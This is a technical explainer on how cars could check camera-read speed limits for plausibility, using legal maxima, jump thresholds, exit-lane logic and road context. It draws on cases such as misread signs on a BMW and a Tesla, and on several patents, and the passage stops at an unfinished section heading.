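In Texas, the road class alone is not enough to find the legal maximum. The Texas Department of Transportation's page *Setting speed limits* gives 70 mph as the general maximum and says the state may go higher only after a traffic or engineering study. According to the department's manual on speed zones, the Texas Transportation Commission may then set 75 mph on any part of the state highway system, 80 mph on parts of two interstates in ten named counties, and up to 85 mph on a highway designed for that speed. The car would therefore also need the county for some interstates, and the individual highway for a road designed for 85 mph.

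A published summary of legal maximum speeds can be wrong. GHSA, the association of state highway safety offices, lists the Texas maximum as 75 mph on urban interstates and other limited-access roads, with 80 or 85 mph only on specified segments of rural interstates. State Highway 130 has the only 85 mph limit in the United States, but it is not an interstate. A plausibility check based on the table would therefore cap the road at 75 mph and reject a correct reading of 85.

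According to TxDOT's manual, cities can set speed limits of up to 75 mph on roads in their jurisdiction, subject to the state's procedures. A rule based strictly on the statute would therefore accept 75 on a residential street, although no city would post it there. A useful threshold for ordinary streets has to come from practice, such as the highest limit that the map records on any residential street in the state. Setting that threshold is an engineering judgment, including how much margin to leave above the highest recorded limit.

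Legal maxima catch more misreadings when they are specific to a state or road class. Suppose the camera misreads only the first digit of a 35 sign. It could then report 15, 25, 45, 55, 65, 75, 85 or 95. A national ceiling of 85 catches only the 95. A state ceiling of 70, the most common one, catches three of the eight wrong readings. A ceiling of 50 for the road class catches five, but still accepts the 45 that McAfee's laboratory classifiers produced. None of the ceilings catches the 15 or the 25. The eight readings are not equally likely, since a 3 looks much more like an 8 than like a 1.

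A lowest plausible limit for each road class could catch some false low readings. The German model by Bahlmann and colleagues permitted nothing below 60 km/h on a motorway. The X5 driver's post includes another owner's report that a Volkswagen Golf slowed from 70 to 30 mph on a British motorway after underestimating the limit. Because 30 is a valid British number below every maximum, only a minimum would have caught the error. But authorities post low limits on motorways during roadworks and after accidents, and a car that ignored those would be dangerous.

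### What Koopman and Cummings wanted

Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, put the Essex case down to missing "sanity checks and cross-checks the OEMs apparently decided not to include." (OEMs are the carmakers.) His full list, as The Ojo-Yoshida Report gives it, has five checks:

- compare the reading with the national speed limit;
- compare it with the limit on a map, since even simple maps hold speed limits, although imperfect ones;
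- take account of the type of road, including the number of lanes, turns and upcoming intersections;
- gauge the speed of other vehicles, including oncoming ones and those on cross streets;
- remember the limit from the car's last trip on the same road.

The list runs roughly from the easiest check to the hardest. The national limit is a single number per country, while the speed of cross traffic requires sensors and a good deal of interpretation. The first check would have been enough to reject the 110 mph reading. The 85 mph reading passes that check in the United States, so Koopman's second or third check would have to catch it.

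Koopman argued that the checks are needed because a camera that reads signs will make a substantial number of mistakes, and he said the carmaker knew this. He also distinguished Speed Limit Assist from automatic emergency braking, which intervenes to make a crash less severe. Speed Limit Assist can itself increase the risk because it can accelerate the car, and Koopman thought a system able to start such a dramatic change should meet a higher standard than driver assistance.

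Missy Cummings, by then a professor at George Mason University, asked why the car had not compared the limit with the known one for that road. Her proposal differs from Koopman's first check in that it tests the *commanded* speed, the speed the car is about to aim for. She wanted code that compares this speed with the mapped limit or with a reasonable speed for the weather. Such a check would catch a bad target speed from any source, including a correctly read sign that belongs to an exit ramp. It would also cover conditions that no sign mentions. She said that a car that can turn on its own wipers should not take an off-ramp too fast in the rain.

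Cummings said such code is not difficult to write and saw its absence as a sign that carmakers had not learned to examine how separate modules behave together, as aviation engineers have long done. As evidence of the danger, she cited the crash reports that American regulators require from companies whose cars have driver assistance. She said these reports include many cases of cars going too fast for the type of road or the weather. The reports support a check on commanded speed, but they are weaker evidence about misread signs because a driver can also set too high a speed by hand.

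Barnden's experience counts against comparing readings with a map. His car had both sign recognition and a navigation system with speed limits, and many times the two disagreed and both were wrong. BMW had the same trouble in Australia, where it withdrew an early version of its speed limit display because some displayed limits were as much as 40 km/h too high. The display combined a camera with stored map data, and carsales' *BMW Australia puts brakes on speed-recognition technology* attributes numerous errors to the navigation data. A rule that trusted such a map would reject correct readings and accept some wrong ones.

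The objection does not apply to the national maximum, which is public, changes perhaps once in a generation, and can be used without a map of individual streets. There seems to be no good reason for a car sold in Britain to lack this figure.

### A ruleset in a patent application

Inventors have applied for patents on checking traffic signs against the law. General Motors filed one application in the United States on 20 July 2023, and Prosecution Insights' *Traffic Sign Prediction for a Vehicle* reproduces the examiner's response.

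The claimed method starts with a prediction rather than a reading. The car uses information about the road, the weather, and nearby people and vehicles to predict which traffic sign ought to be there. The prediction can come from fixed rules, machine learning, or fuzzy logic, which treats statements as true to a degree. The last two produce several candidate signs, each with a confidence value. The car then compares the predicted sign with a "predetermined ruleset" that includes rules from traffic laws or standards. If they conflict, the car modifies the prediction, and the automated driving system adjusts its planned path to suit the result.

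A predicted speed limit of 85 mph on a residential street would be a natural candidate for such a correction, although that example is not in the claim. The claim also does not specify how the car should choose the new sign. Choosing one is harder than rejecting 85, because a law that rules out 85 still allows 25, 30, 35 and several other values.

The examiner rejected every pending claim as obvious in light of earlier inventions. The action was not final, so GM could still amend the claims or argue for them. For the ruleset, the examiner relied on an application by Tamilarasan, published in 2022, that is closer to an ordinary plausibility check. According to the examiner, Tamilarasan's system compares the limit that the camera reads with indirect evidence such as regional speed limit policies. If it finds the reading wrong, it ignores the sign and controls the car's speed using a limit from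 another source, such as the map.

In the rejection, a patent examiner treated checking a sign against traffic law as an obvious step by the time GM applied. The idea was therefore in the public record, but neither application establishes that any car on the road uses it.

### How these rules go wrong

Every rule except the step test can produce both false rejections, where it rejects a correct reading, and missed errors, where it accepts a wrong one. A bad threshold causes one or the other, depending on whether it is too low or too high. Most bad thresholds come from a mistake about the car's location or the law that applies there.

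Parallel roads are the classic difficulty, because satellite positioning can easily be off by the few meters that separate them. In Texas, frontage roads with a lower limit run alongside the 85 mph toll road. If a car on a frontage road wrongly placed itself on the toll road, a mistake that Tesla's manual warns of, it would accept a misread 85. If a car on the toll road placed itself on the frontage road, it would reject the toll road's real signs.

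A simple list of valid speed limits sometimes handles parallel roads better than a map does. Another driver in the forum thread complained that the car flashed 10 mph on a 30 mph road because it had detected the road running alongside. It did the same on a 60 mph road beside the Aldermaston nuclear weapons site, where the perimeter road has a 10 mph limit. A list of valid British speed limits would reject both readings without any data on the road layout. The car would also ignore the 10 mph limit when it was actually on the site, but this seems a minor drawback.

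Borders create the same problem on a larger scale. Utah posts 80 mph on some highways and Colorado's maximum is 75, so a car that has just entered Utah but still applies Colorado's table would reject a correct 80 mph sign. On the Irish border, the unit also changes. A car that has crossed from Northern Ireland into the Republic and still uses mph would reject a correct 100 km/h sign, but it would accept a 60 km/h sign as 60 mph, which is nearly 100 km/h.

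EU rules allow longer-lasting errors of this kind. The European Commission lets carmakers either detect the country automatically or have the driver select it in a menu, and the system must keep a manual selection after the car restarts. If a driver crosses a border and forgets to change the selection, the system could use the wrong table for the whole trip. Where limits differ between regions of one country, as in Belgium, the system may use the more common one.

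Legal maxima also change. US states have steadily raised the limits on some stretches of road since 1995, according to Heavy Duty Trucking. Ohio, for example, went from 65 to 70 mph on rural interstates. On the day such a law takes effect, a car with the old table starts rejecting every correct 70 mph sign it passes. If a limit is lowered, the old threshold is too high, which is harder to notice because nothing on the display changes.

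Carmakers in the EU must offer map updates at least once a year, free for the first seven years of a car's life. After that they may charge, although the European Commission expects the system to stay reliable for at least 14 years. An owner who declines to pay may drive for years with outdated limits. A table of national maxima would go out of date far more slowly than the limits of individual streets, which is another reason to keep the two separate.

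In September 2023, Wales lowered the default speed limit on most streets with street lighting from 30 to 20 mph. The national maximum did not change, so a rule that rejects readings above 70 mph still works there. However, a rule that rejects readings above the default in built-up areas would reject correct readings of 30 mph signs, which Welsh councils put up on streets where they kept the old limit. A car that still uses the old default may show 30 on a street without signs, and a plausibility check cannot correct this because there is no sign reading to test.

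Alabama's default limits are 30 mph in urban areas, 45 mph on paved rural county roads and 65 mph on four-lane roads, according to doc.surf's *Speed limits in the United States by jurisdiction*. Since an authority often puts up a sign because the default is wrong for that road, a road-class rule that used these defaults as ceilings would fail most often on the signs that drivers need most.

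## Rules on sudden changes and on the order of signs

A jump rule compares a new reading with the previous limit. If the two differ by more than a set threshold, the car rejects the reading or waits for a second sign with the same number. The rule requires only the previous limit, without a map or a table of laws, and it can catch errors that a check against the legal maximum would miss. For example, a reading of 85 mph on a 35 mph street in Texas does not exceed the state maximum, but it is 50 mph above the previous limit.

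This is the version that waits for a second sign:

```
INPUTS
    reading      new speed value from the camera system
    limit        limit in force before the reading
    held         last reading that failed the test, if any

IF |reading − limit| > threshold AND reading ≠ held
    keep the limit, and store the reading as held
ELSE
    adopt the reading as the new limit, and clear held
```

If a car on a 35 mph street reads 85 from one altered sign, it holds the 85 without adopting it and discards it at the next genuine 35 sign. If the limit really has changed by a large amount, the car adopts the new value one sign late and could miss the two-second deadline in the EU approval test.

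### Choosing the threshold

The table below applies three thresholds to eight speed limit changes, in mph. The wrong readings come from cases already described, and the correct ones are typical American changes. The thresholds are illustrative and do not come from any car.

| Change | Reading is | Difference | Threshold 10 | Threshold 30 | Threshold 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 to 45, McAfee's laboratory test | wrong | +10 | accepts | accepts | accepts |
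| 65 to 55, entering roadworks | correct | −10 | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| 30 to 55, leaving a small town | correct | +25 | rejects | accepts | accepts |
| 35 to 70, joining an interstate | correct | +35 | rejects | rejects | accepts |
| 70 to 30, VW Golf on a motorway | wrong | −40 | rejects | rejects | accepts |
| 35 to 85, altered sign | wrong | +50 | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| 70 to 5, British motorway | wrong | −65 | rejects | rejects | rejects |
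| 30 to 110, Essex village | wrong | +80 | rejects | rejects | rejects |

A threshold of 10 mph catches all the large errors, but it also rejects the new limit whenever the driver leaves a town or joins a highway. A threshold of 45 mph accepts those changes, but also the false 30 on the motorway. A threshold between 35 and 40 mph would get seven of the eight cases right, but only because of which examples the table includes. A driver who joins a 70 mph interstate from a 25 mph street makes a lawful jump of 45 mph, which is larger than the Golf's error. No threshold can catch the misread 45 without also rejecting ordinary changes of 10 mph.

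### How large a lawful change can be

Official guidance on placing signs gives some idea of what changes in the speed limit a car should expect. For roadworks, FHWA advises American authorities to plan for a reduction of no more than 10 mph unless something in the work zone requires more, in which case they should lower the limit in steps before the slowest point. According to its manual, large reductions, such as 30 mph, make drivers' speeds more uneven and increase the potential for crashes. Maryland SHA (2024), the state's highway administration, explains that cautious drivers obey the lower limit while aggressive ones continue at close to the old speed. Its guidelines mention an option to reduce the limit by 15 mph on roads where it is normally 70 mph.

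This is guidance, so a sudden drop of 30 mph at American roadworks would be unusual but could still be correct. TxDOT's *TMUTCD 2025* (2025), the Texas edition of the national sign manual, recommends a Reduced Speed Limit Ahead sign wherever the limit falls by more than 10 mph. A speed limit sign with the same number must follow where the new limit begins. A car could therefore accept a large drop if it had just passed an advance sign with the same number, though the manual is not evidence that any car has such a rule. A camera system could also mistake the advance sign for an ordinary speed limit sign and apply the lower limit too early.

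German guidance treats motorways and other roads differently. *Allgemeine Verwaltungsvorschrift zur Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung (VwV-StVO)* (2001), the federal instructions to the authorities that put up signs, permits stepped reductions only on motorways and similar roads. A step should be at most 40 km/h, and the spacing of the signs depends on its size:

minimum distance in meters = 10 × difference in km/h

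A drop from 120 to 80 km/h needs 400 m, which a car covers in 12 seconds at the higher speed. After a stretch with no limit, the first sign should normally show 120 km/h. A rule on sudden changes needs a special case here because there is no earlier limit to compare with the new one.

Some lawful reductions come from signs that are not fixed beside the road. In a plan by Autobahn GmbH (2024), the state company that runs the motorways, a vehicle escorting a heavy load displays a limit of 100 km/h. This limit must not be higher than the one on the fixed signs. Maps cannot include such a sign because it moves with the load.

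On other rural roads, the default limit is 100 km/h. Authorities may lower the limit in steps before a town only if drivers cannot see the town sign in time, which normally means from at least 100 m away. The limit at the edge of a German village therefore usually drops from 100 to 50 km/h in one step, which is more than the largest recommended step on a motorway. Rural roadworks may now have a similar drop. Strassenausstatter (2023), a supplier of road equipment, reports that current guidelines no longer call for an intermediate 70 sign there, only the 50. A threshold for sudden changes on German roads should therefore depend on the road class, and it can be tighter on motorways even though traffic is fastest there.

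Such a threshold works only if the car reads nearly every sign. In Verkündung Bayern's *Regelplan D III / 2L-2BY*, a Bavarian plan for short-term motorway works, the limit goes from 120 to 100 to 80 km/h. A car that misses the 100 sign registers a drop of 40 instead of 20. If the limit before the works was 130 and the car misses both the 120 and 100 signs, the drop is 50, and a 40 km/h threshold rejects a correct reading of 80.

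The research system in the work-zone road test recognized about 54% of the speed limit signs, so it would miss two in a row about 21% of the time if the misses were independent (0.46² ≈ 0.21). But the Bavarian plan shows the 80 limit twice, so a car that waits for a second sign could still adopt the right limit before it reaches the works.

Signs without a number are harder to handle. The EU's catalog of signs for speed assistance (*Katalog der Verkehrszeichen* in German) has one code for the national limit for a type of road and another for a canceled limit. A car with a jump rule has to update its stored limit in both cases. If it enters a German village without registering the town sign, as the older Volvo V40 would, its stored limit stays at the country road's 100 when the actual limit drops to 50. When it then reads a 30 outside a school, it compares the 30 with the 100 and rejects it.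 Waiting for a second sign may not help, because the German instructions limit these 30 km/h stretches to 300 m.

### The exit-lane system from Mines ParisTech

A car can misapply a sign without any suspicious jump in the speed limit. Near a motorway exit, for example, the camera can read an exit-lane limit that is only 20 or 30 km/h below the limit in force. To reject it, the car needs to track which signs it has passed and whether it has changed lanes since.

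*Joint Interpretation of On-Board Vision and Static GPS Cartography* (Bargeton, Moutarde and colleagues, 2010) describes a prototype that does this, built at Mines ParisTech, a French engineering school. It uses the camera's readings, the limit from a map, and a lane-change detector. The camera system recognized about 90% of speed limit signs and 80% of the small arrow plates that restrict a limit to an exit lane. The lane-change detector finds lane markings with the Hough transform, a standard method for finding lines in an image, and tracks how they move sideways.

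The prototype is always in one of three states:

- In the standard state, it accepts any limit the camera reads from a sign without a plate.
- When it reads a limit with an exit plate, it enters the "exit-lane sign detected" state. It still accepts only limits without a plate, and ignores the exit limit unless the car later takes that lane.
- When the car moves into the exit lane, it enters the exit-lane state, in which it accepts only decreases.

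Under another general rule, the system adopts the map's speed limit if the accepted limit is too old and the map shows no other road very close by with a different limit.

In an example from Bargeton and colleagues, the limit is 80 km/h on the main road and 50 in the exit lane. When the car passes a 50 sign with an exit plate, the system keeps the limit at 80, and it switches to 50 once the car moves into the exit lane. The camera then reads an 80 sign on the left that applies only to the main road. The map also gives 80, because the navigation system has mistakenly placed the car on the main road. Although the camera and the map both give the wrong limit, the system keeps 50 because 80 would be an increase.

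A method that only weighs the camera against the map cannot get this right. Earlier systems did this with belief theory, in which each source assigns degrees of belief to the possible limits. Suppose the camera supports 80 with a belief of 0.7, the map supports it with 0.8, and neither supports any other value. (These numbers are invented for illustration.) The combined belief in 80 is then:

1 − (1 − 0.7) × (1 − 0.8) = 0.94

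The agreement between the two sources makes the wrong answer look more certain, and changing the weights doesn't help because neither source supports 50. The formula also treats the sources as independent, although both errors here come from the main road running right beside the exit lane. The lane change provides separate evidence of which road the car is on, and the rule against increases lets that evidence override the two sources.

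The result depends on the earlier steps. If the system missed the exit plate, as it did about one time in five, it would accept the 50 as the main road's limit. If it missed the lane change, it would never enter the exit-lane state and would accept the 80. The exit-lane state also has to end at the right time, because a car that stayed in it on the next road would reject every increase in the limit.

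Bargeton and colleagues tested the prototype in real time in their own vehicle, on "several typical potentially problematic situations." They report no large trial and no error rate for the complete system. They planned to tune its parameters with longer tests and to investigate whether it needed more states for other common problems, such as a sign between two adjacent roads. Their example is good evidence that the logic can solve a problem that weighting cannot, but it does not show how often the system would be right in everyday driving.

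### Ford's exit-ramp patent

A Ford patent addresses the same problem but does not rely on an exit plate or a map. Roeber, Gunia and colleagues (2015), in *Device and method for traffic sign recognition*, have the camera find the start and end of the exit ramp, using software that many cars already have for keeping in lane. In countries that drive on the right, the car treats speed limits as ramp limits if four conditions hold:

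- all the signs are on the right-hand side;
- the first sign is no more than a set distance before the start of the ramp;
- the start and end of the ramp are no more than a second set distance apart;
- the last sign is no more than a third set distance beyond the end of the ramp.

The patent gives no values for the distances. While the car stays in its lane or moves left, it does not show the ramp limits. If it moves right, or the driver signals right, it shows the last ramp limit it passed and treats later signs normally. If it passes the end of the ramp without taking the ramp, it discards the ramp limits. It treats signs on the left or on both sides of the road as ordinary limits.

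This logic can catch errors that a jump rule misses. Roeber and colleagues note that limits on exit ramps often fall in steps, so each reading may be close enough to the last to pass a jump rule. But the test for leaving the motorway is rather crude. A driver who overtakes a truck near an exit and then moves back to the right also meets the condition, and the car would show the ramp limit while still on the motorway.

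### Increases and decreases

The exit-lane state in the Mines ParisTech prototype blocks only increases, and a jump rule can do the same. A car that rejected large increases but accepted all decreases would not have accelerated toward 110 mph in the Essex village. Koopman told The Ojo-Yoshida Report that the BMW "could have taken the minimum of several sources of data," which would also have prevented the acceleration if another source had the correct limit.

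Checks can reasonably be stricter about increases than decreases, because wrongly rejecting an increase leaves the car with a limit that is too low, which is often just a nuisance, while wrongly rejecting a decrease may leave it showing 120 km/h where people are working next to the traffic. But lawful increases are often large and come in a single step, for example when a driver leaves a village or joins a motorway, so a strict rule on increases will reject many correct readings.

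In the United States, the FHWA permits an End Road Work sign, a speed limit sign or another sign at the end of roadworks, but does not require any particular one. A car that recognizes only numbers may therefore have no new limit to read, and could keep the roadworks limit long after the works have ended.

A rule that blocks only increases does not catch a false low limit. Taking the minimum across sources makes this problem worse, because a single wrong low value determines the result. If the camera reads 5 mph and the map gives 70 mph, the result is 5 mph.

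### The 5 mph reading on a motorway

Such an error can last for many miles. Colin Barnden's car showed 5 mph for about 30 miles on a 70 mph British motorway, a distance that takes about 26 minutes at the speed limit. The instrument cluster turned red, but the system was only advisory, so Barnden ignored it. He pointed out that if the system had enforced the limit, the car would have been doing 5 mph and a heavy truck could have run into it from behind. The account gives no cause for the 5 mph reading.

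A jump rule that covered decreases would have rejected the 5, which was 65 mph below the previous limit. A rule that covered only increases would have accepted the 5 and then rejected the 70 on the next correct sign as an implausible increase from 5. The car could have gone on rejecting correct signs for the rest of the trip. Barnden's car recovered at the next speed limit sign, so it apparently had no strict rule of this kind, or had one that could be reset.

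The problem is that a jump rule measures the difference between two values but cannot determine which one is wrong. If the car has stored a wrong limit, it rejects the correct one whenever:

|correct limit − stored limit| > threshold

If a jump rule rejects changes of more than 40 mph, a car with a stored limit below 30 mph will reject the correct 70 mph limit on a motorway. The rule therefore needs a reset condition that specifies when the car should stop using the stored limit.

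One such condition is that the system accepts a reading only after a second matching sign. This should work well on German motorways, where the federal instructions recommend repeating speed limit signs every 1,000 m. In Barnden's case, the second sign might have been another 30 miles away.

The car can also discard a limit after a certain time or distance, as in the 1998 DaimlerChrysler patent. This removes a false 5 without needing another sign, but it also removes correct limits on long stretches without signs. What the driver sees then depends on the fallback. The rule in the Mines ParisTech prototype is more selective because it replaces an old limit with the map's value only if no road very close by has a different limit. On an isolated stretch of motorway, it would have changed Barnden's 5 back to 70 if the map was right. Near an exit, it would keep the stored limit, because the car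 might be matched to the wrong road on the map.

The car should also clear the stored limit when it turns onto another road or passes a sign that ends the restriction.

In a short passage outside the patent's legal claims, Roeber and colleagues suggest a jump rule based on the car's current speed instead of the stored limit. It would suppress a limit that is extremely implausible for that speed, such as a 30 km/h reading when the car is traveling at 110. This rule would probably have rejected Barnden's 5. Even if the 5 had got through, the car would have accepted the next 70 sign because it was still traveling at about that speed.

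But a driver who entered a real 30 km/h zone at 110 would get no warning, despite badly needing one. The rule also works less well if the car can slow itself down. A car that had slowed down for the false 5 km/h limit would be traveling so slowly that the correct limit of 70 might look implausible.

Resetting the stored limit has a drawback too, because the car then has nothing to compare the next reading with and must accept it or rely on other checks. This will happen often after a turn, because authorities tend to put signs there. The German instructions recommend repeating a speed limit after junctions where drivers unfamiliar with the area are likely to turn in. If the Tesla in McAfee's demonstration had no stored limit when it reached the altered sign, even a well-designed jump rule would have accepted the reading of 85.

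## Rules on built-up areas, road shape and traffic

A context rule compares a recognized speed limit with what the car's sensors detect around it, such as houses, bends and other vehicles. It can therefore check the first sign after the car turns onto a new street, when there may be no earlier limit for comparison.

A context rule provides weaker evidence than a legal maximum because it relies on the usual connection between a road's appearance and its speed limit, and authorities make exceptions for various local reasons.

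### How a car can tell that it is in a town

The most direct evidence of a built-up area is the town sign, where the urban default limit begins. Unlike the older V40, a Volvo with built-in navigation responds to this sign by taking the limit from the navigation unit, according to Volvo Cars' *Road Sign Information and Sensus Navigation*. A plausibility check could also use the sign to switch on an urban cap on accepted limits. The check would then also depend on the sign at the far end of town, because a car that missed it would keep the cap and reject correct readings of 80 or 100 km/h in the countryside.

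A map can indicate that a car is in a town even if the car hasn't detected a sign. *System And Computer-implemented Method For Validating A Road Object*, a patent application, compares the location of an object observed by a car with the administrative boundaries in a map. It also allows for correcting the stored boundary based on the observation. But an administrative boundary is a poor guide to where the built-up area ends, since a municipality may include miles of farmland and a suburb may extend past the city line. Maps also depend partly on town signs. HERE's *Road attributes*, a guide for editors of the company's map, allows for speed limits derived from these signs under each country's rules, so an editor who overlooks a sign may pass the error on to every car that uses the map.

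In Britain, roads with lit street lighting generally have a 30 mph limit unless otherwise specified, according to a Highway Code note cited by McLachlan, Neil and colleagues (2021) in *Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law*. A camera can detect lamp posts, but they don't prove that the road is in a town. Mullen (2019), in the Ford patent *Perception-based speed limit estimation and learning*, lists street lights among the features of an interstate highway.

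The same patent lists many clues from buildings and their surroundings. Garage doors and walkways suggest a house, and sidewalks, curbs, driveways, mailboxes and parked cars suggest a residential street. These clues don't need a map, so they work even on a housing estate too new to be mapped. They fail where houses line a fast main road, or where a hedge blocks the camera's view of the clues.

Because the four kinds of evidence fail in different places, a sensible rule would require at least two of them. This version for Britain is an illustration and does not come from any car:

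```
INPUTS
    reading     speed value from the camera system, in mph
    evidence    how many of these are true:
                  the map places the car inside a town
                  the car has passed a town sign
                  there are street lights
                  there are houses or driveways on both sides
    fast_road   true if the map shows a motorway or dual carriageway

IF evidence ≥ 2 AND fast_road is false AND reading > 50
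    reject the reading
```

### Two readings of 80 mph in 30 mph areas

McLachlan and colleagues tested the assistance systems of three cars against British road rules. Two, a Vauxhall Insignia and a BMW 740Li, could read speed limit signs. On repeated trips past a 30 mph sign on an urban lane, the BMW consistently read 80. The car's map apparently had the correct limit, but the camera's value overrode it and the driver saw 80. The testers believe that BMW gave the camera priority as a safety feature, so that the car would adopt lower temporary limits at roadworks.

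A cap would have preserved that benefit, because the camera could still have replaced a mapped 30 with a 20 while the rule above rejected the 80. Comparing each new reading with the limit from the last trip, one of the checks on Koopman's list, might have made this error worse, because the BMW read 80 every time and the remembered limit would have matched it.

The other case is a Hyundai i20 in Greater Manchester. In *Is technology ruining new cars?*, an April 2025 article for the consumer magazine Which?, Passingham reports that the car had constantly misread limits since its delivery at the end of 2023, for example advising 80 mph in a 30 mph zone. Hyundai replied that it regularly tests its cars on real roads and improves their software where possible, which does not explain the 80 mph reading. This is one owner's account, without a photograph or a count of the errors, while McLachlan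 and colleagues photographed the BMW's display and drove past the sign several times.

Both errors could have been caught without a built-up-area rule. Britain has no 80 mph limit, so a list of valid limits or a check against the national maximum would have rejected both readings. The rule is more useful for limits that are legal elsewhere in the same country, such as a reading of 70 on a British high street or 85 on a residential street in Texas.

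This kind of rule becomes harder to apply as the wrong number gets smaller. Passingham mentions that cars in Britain commonly misread unofficial 5 mph signs as 50 and "3 t" weight limits as 30. The illustrative rule accepts both errors. Lowering its threshold to 40 would catch the false 50, but would also reject real 50 signs. No threshold for towns could catch the false 30, because 30 is the most common urban limit in the country.

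Real signs above 30 mph are common in British towns, where many main roads have limits of 40 or 50 mph and some dual carriageways keep the national limit of 70. The rule therefore needs an exemption for fast roads, but a car on a motorway could still reject the motorway's signs if its system wrongly places it on a parallel town road.

In the EU, such a false rejection would also conflict with an aim of the approval rules for speed assistance. In a recital, the part of a regulation that explains its purpose, the European Commission gives a real sign with a number precedence over all other information in the vehicle. Rejecting the reading is consistent with this when the camera has misread a 30 sign as 80. But the car has only the camera's reading, so it cannot distinguish a misread sign from a correctly read one that the rule treats as implausible.

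### The lateral acceleration in a bend

A car in a bend accelerates sideways, toward the inside of the bend. This lateral acceleration depends on the speed v, in meters per second, and the radius R of the bend, in meters:

a = v² / R

On a bend with a radius of 150 m, a car travelling at 35 mph (15.6 m/s) has a lateral acceleration of about 1.6 m/s², which passengers barely notice. At 85 mph (38.0 m/s), the acceleration is about 9.6 m/s², which is almost as strong as gravity and at or beyond what ordinary tires can manage on a dry road. The speed is 2.4 times as high, but the acceleration is nearly six times as high because it increases with the square of the speed.

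A plausibility check based on this formula would need the radius and a maximum acceleration, and would reject a reading if:

reading² / R > maximum acceleration

The car could get the curve's radius from the map or estimate it from lane markings. Carmakers already use such data. *Map Attribute Validation using Historic Floating Car Data and Anomaly Detection Techniques*, a 2020 study by Esselborn, Misera and colleagues from Porsche and the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, names road curvature as one of the map attributes that matter for automated speed control.

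With a maximum of 3 m/s² (again an illustration), the rule would accept 35 on the 150 m bend and reject 85. It would also accept the 45 that McAfee's laboratory classifiers produced, which gives an acceleration of 2.7 m/s². On a straight street, the radius is effectively infinite and the acceleration is zero, so the rule would accept any speed limit.

The worse problem is that it rejects real limits. This table gives the lateral acceleration in m/s² for three speeds and three radii:

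| Radius of bend | 35 mph | 60 mph | 85 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 8.2 | 24.0 | 48.1 |
| 150 m | 1.6 | 4.8 | 9.6 |
| 500 m | 0.5 | 1.4 | 2.9 |

Narrow country lanes in Britain can have a 60 mph limit, because 60 is the default on single carriageways outside built-up areas. Many of these lanes have bends with a radius as small as 30 m, where a car at 60 mph would need 24 m/s² of lateral acceleration, more than any ordinary car can reach. The limit is still lawful because it sets only the maximum speed for a stretch of road, and drivers must slow down for bends themselves. American authorities follow the same principle when they leave the limit unchanged and add an advisory speed to a curve warning sign.

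The formula is more useful for checking very high limits. Texas may post 85 mph only on a highway designed for that speed, and such a highway would not have a 150 m bend. A reading of 85 mph just before such a bend is therefore probably wrong, whereas a reading of 60 mph in Britain could be correct. The car would have to check the map ahead, since the bend may come a mile after the sign.

It makes more sense to apply the formula to the car than to the sign. The highest speed for a chosen maximum acceleration is:

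v = √(maximum acceleration × R)

For 3 m/s² and 150 m, this comes to 21.2 m/s, or about 47 mph. A cruise control that aimed for the lower of this speed and the recognized speed limit would take the bend at 47 mph or less, whether the limit was a lawful 60 or a misread 85. This is close to the check on commanded speed that Missy Cummings proposed. But the cap does not correct the reading, so a car that had misread the limit as 85 would speed up again once the road straightened.

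Engineers already apply lateral acceleration limits to a car's own movement. Justia's *Patents Assigned to ZENUITY* lists a patent that Zenuity, a Swedish driver-assistance company, holds jointly with Volvo. The patented system controls steering, not speed. It compares a preset limit with the car's current lateral acceleration and uses the difference to restrict how hard the automated steering can turn the wheel.

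### Lanes and junctions

Lane count and junctions are better evidence about a legal limit than a single bend, because they indicate what kind of road it is. In the United States, a camera can infer much of this from the lane markings. According to Mullen's patent, a yellow line along the left edge of the road means that all lanes run in the same direction, and a yellow line between lanes means two-way traffic. A rule could reject any reading above 75 mph on a road with two-way traffic, or on one with driveways and crossroads.

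In Britain, the car needs this information even to interpret some signs. The national speed limit sign, a white disc with a black diagonal bar, means 60 mph on a single carriageway and 70 mph on a dual one. Passingham reports that a car brand that was new to Britain had not set up its car to recognize the sign when Thatcham Research assessed it.

These rules can only cast doubt on a high recognized limit, for example on a narrow street with many side roads. A wide road doesn't confirm a high limit, because many six-lane city avenues have limits of 35 or 40 mph. Mullen also notes that wider roads generally, but not always, have higher limits. A low cap for two-way roads would fail in Texas, which can post 75 mph on any part of its state highway system, including rural roads with one lane each way.

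Junctions also create a timing problem. The European Commission's road safety guidance notes that authorities usually need to put a speed limit sign just after a junction. When a car turns and reaches that sign, most of its recent camera footage shows the road it just left. A driver who turns from a residential street onto a highway could pass a 65 sign while the rule is still counting the residential street's driveways. The map can help, but only if the car has already detected the turn.

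### Ford's estimate from the roadside

Mullen's patent estimates the speed limit from such clues. The car's cameras, radar, lidar and ultrasound sensors detect the road's features, and a model derives the estimate from them. The model can use fixed parameters or learn from experience. The patent gives 25 or 35 mph or less for a residential street, 35 or 45 or less for a commercial or industrial street, and 55 or 65 or more for an interstate. Wide shoulders and rumble strips raise the estimate. The residential figure is realistic at least in California, where the default in residential areas is 25 mph according to Google.

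If the clues fit several limits, the system can choose the lowest, to avoid speeding, or the highest, to save time. It passes the chosen limit to the driver or the automated driving system and can label it as an estimate.

The "sanity check" in the patent tests the vehicle's speed, not the sign. The system estimates a limit only when it has no "arbitrated" limit, meaning a high-confidence limit from a source such as a map or a detected sign. A misread 85 would count as a detected sign and take priority over an estimate of 25. The system would then use the 85 as a training example, so its model would associate sidewalks and driveways with 85 mph. One such example would have little effect, but a car like the BMW, which misread the same sign on every trip, could add it many times.

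Turning the estimate into a plausibility check would be simple, though the patent doesn't describe doing so. The car would make the estimate first and reject any sign that exceeded it by more than a set margin. With an estimate of 35 mph and a margin of 15 mph, it would reject the 85 and accept the 45. However, the car could also reject a real sign because the street looks like one with a lower limit.

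### Why traffic carries information about the limit

Drivers who know a road tend to drive near its limit, regardless of what a camera has read. Authorities also often set limits by measuring traffic. According to *Methods for Setting Posted Speed Limits* (2012), from Minnesota's transportation department (MnDOT), the state traditionally measures the speed that 85% of free-flowing vehicles do not exceed, and also considers other factors. *Development of a Posted Speed Limit Setting Procedure and Tool*, from the American highway research program NCHRP, describes another method, in which users start from the road class, adjust for risks in the road's design, and then compare the proposed limit with actual speeds.

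Traffic can also help determine which sign applies, which rules about numbers cannot do. Esselborn and colleagues point out that cameras are good at reading signs but often cannot make this distinction. If a car on a motorway keeps a steady speed past an exit sign for 50 km/h, that is evidence that the limit applies to another lane.

### HERE's sign reliability factor

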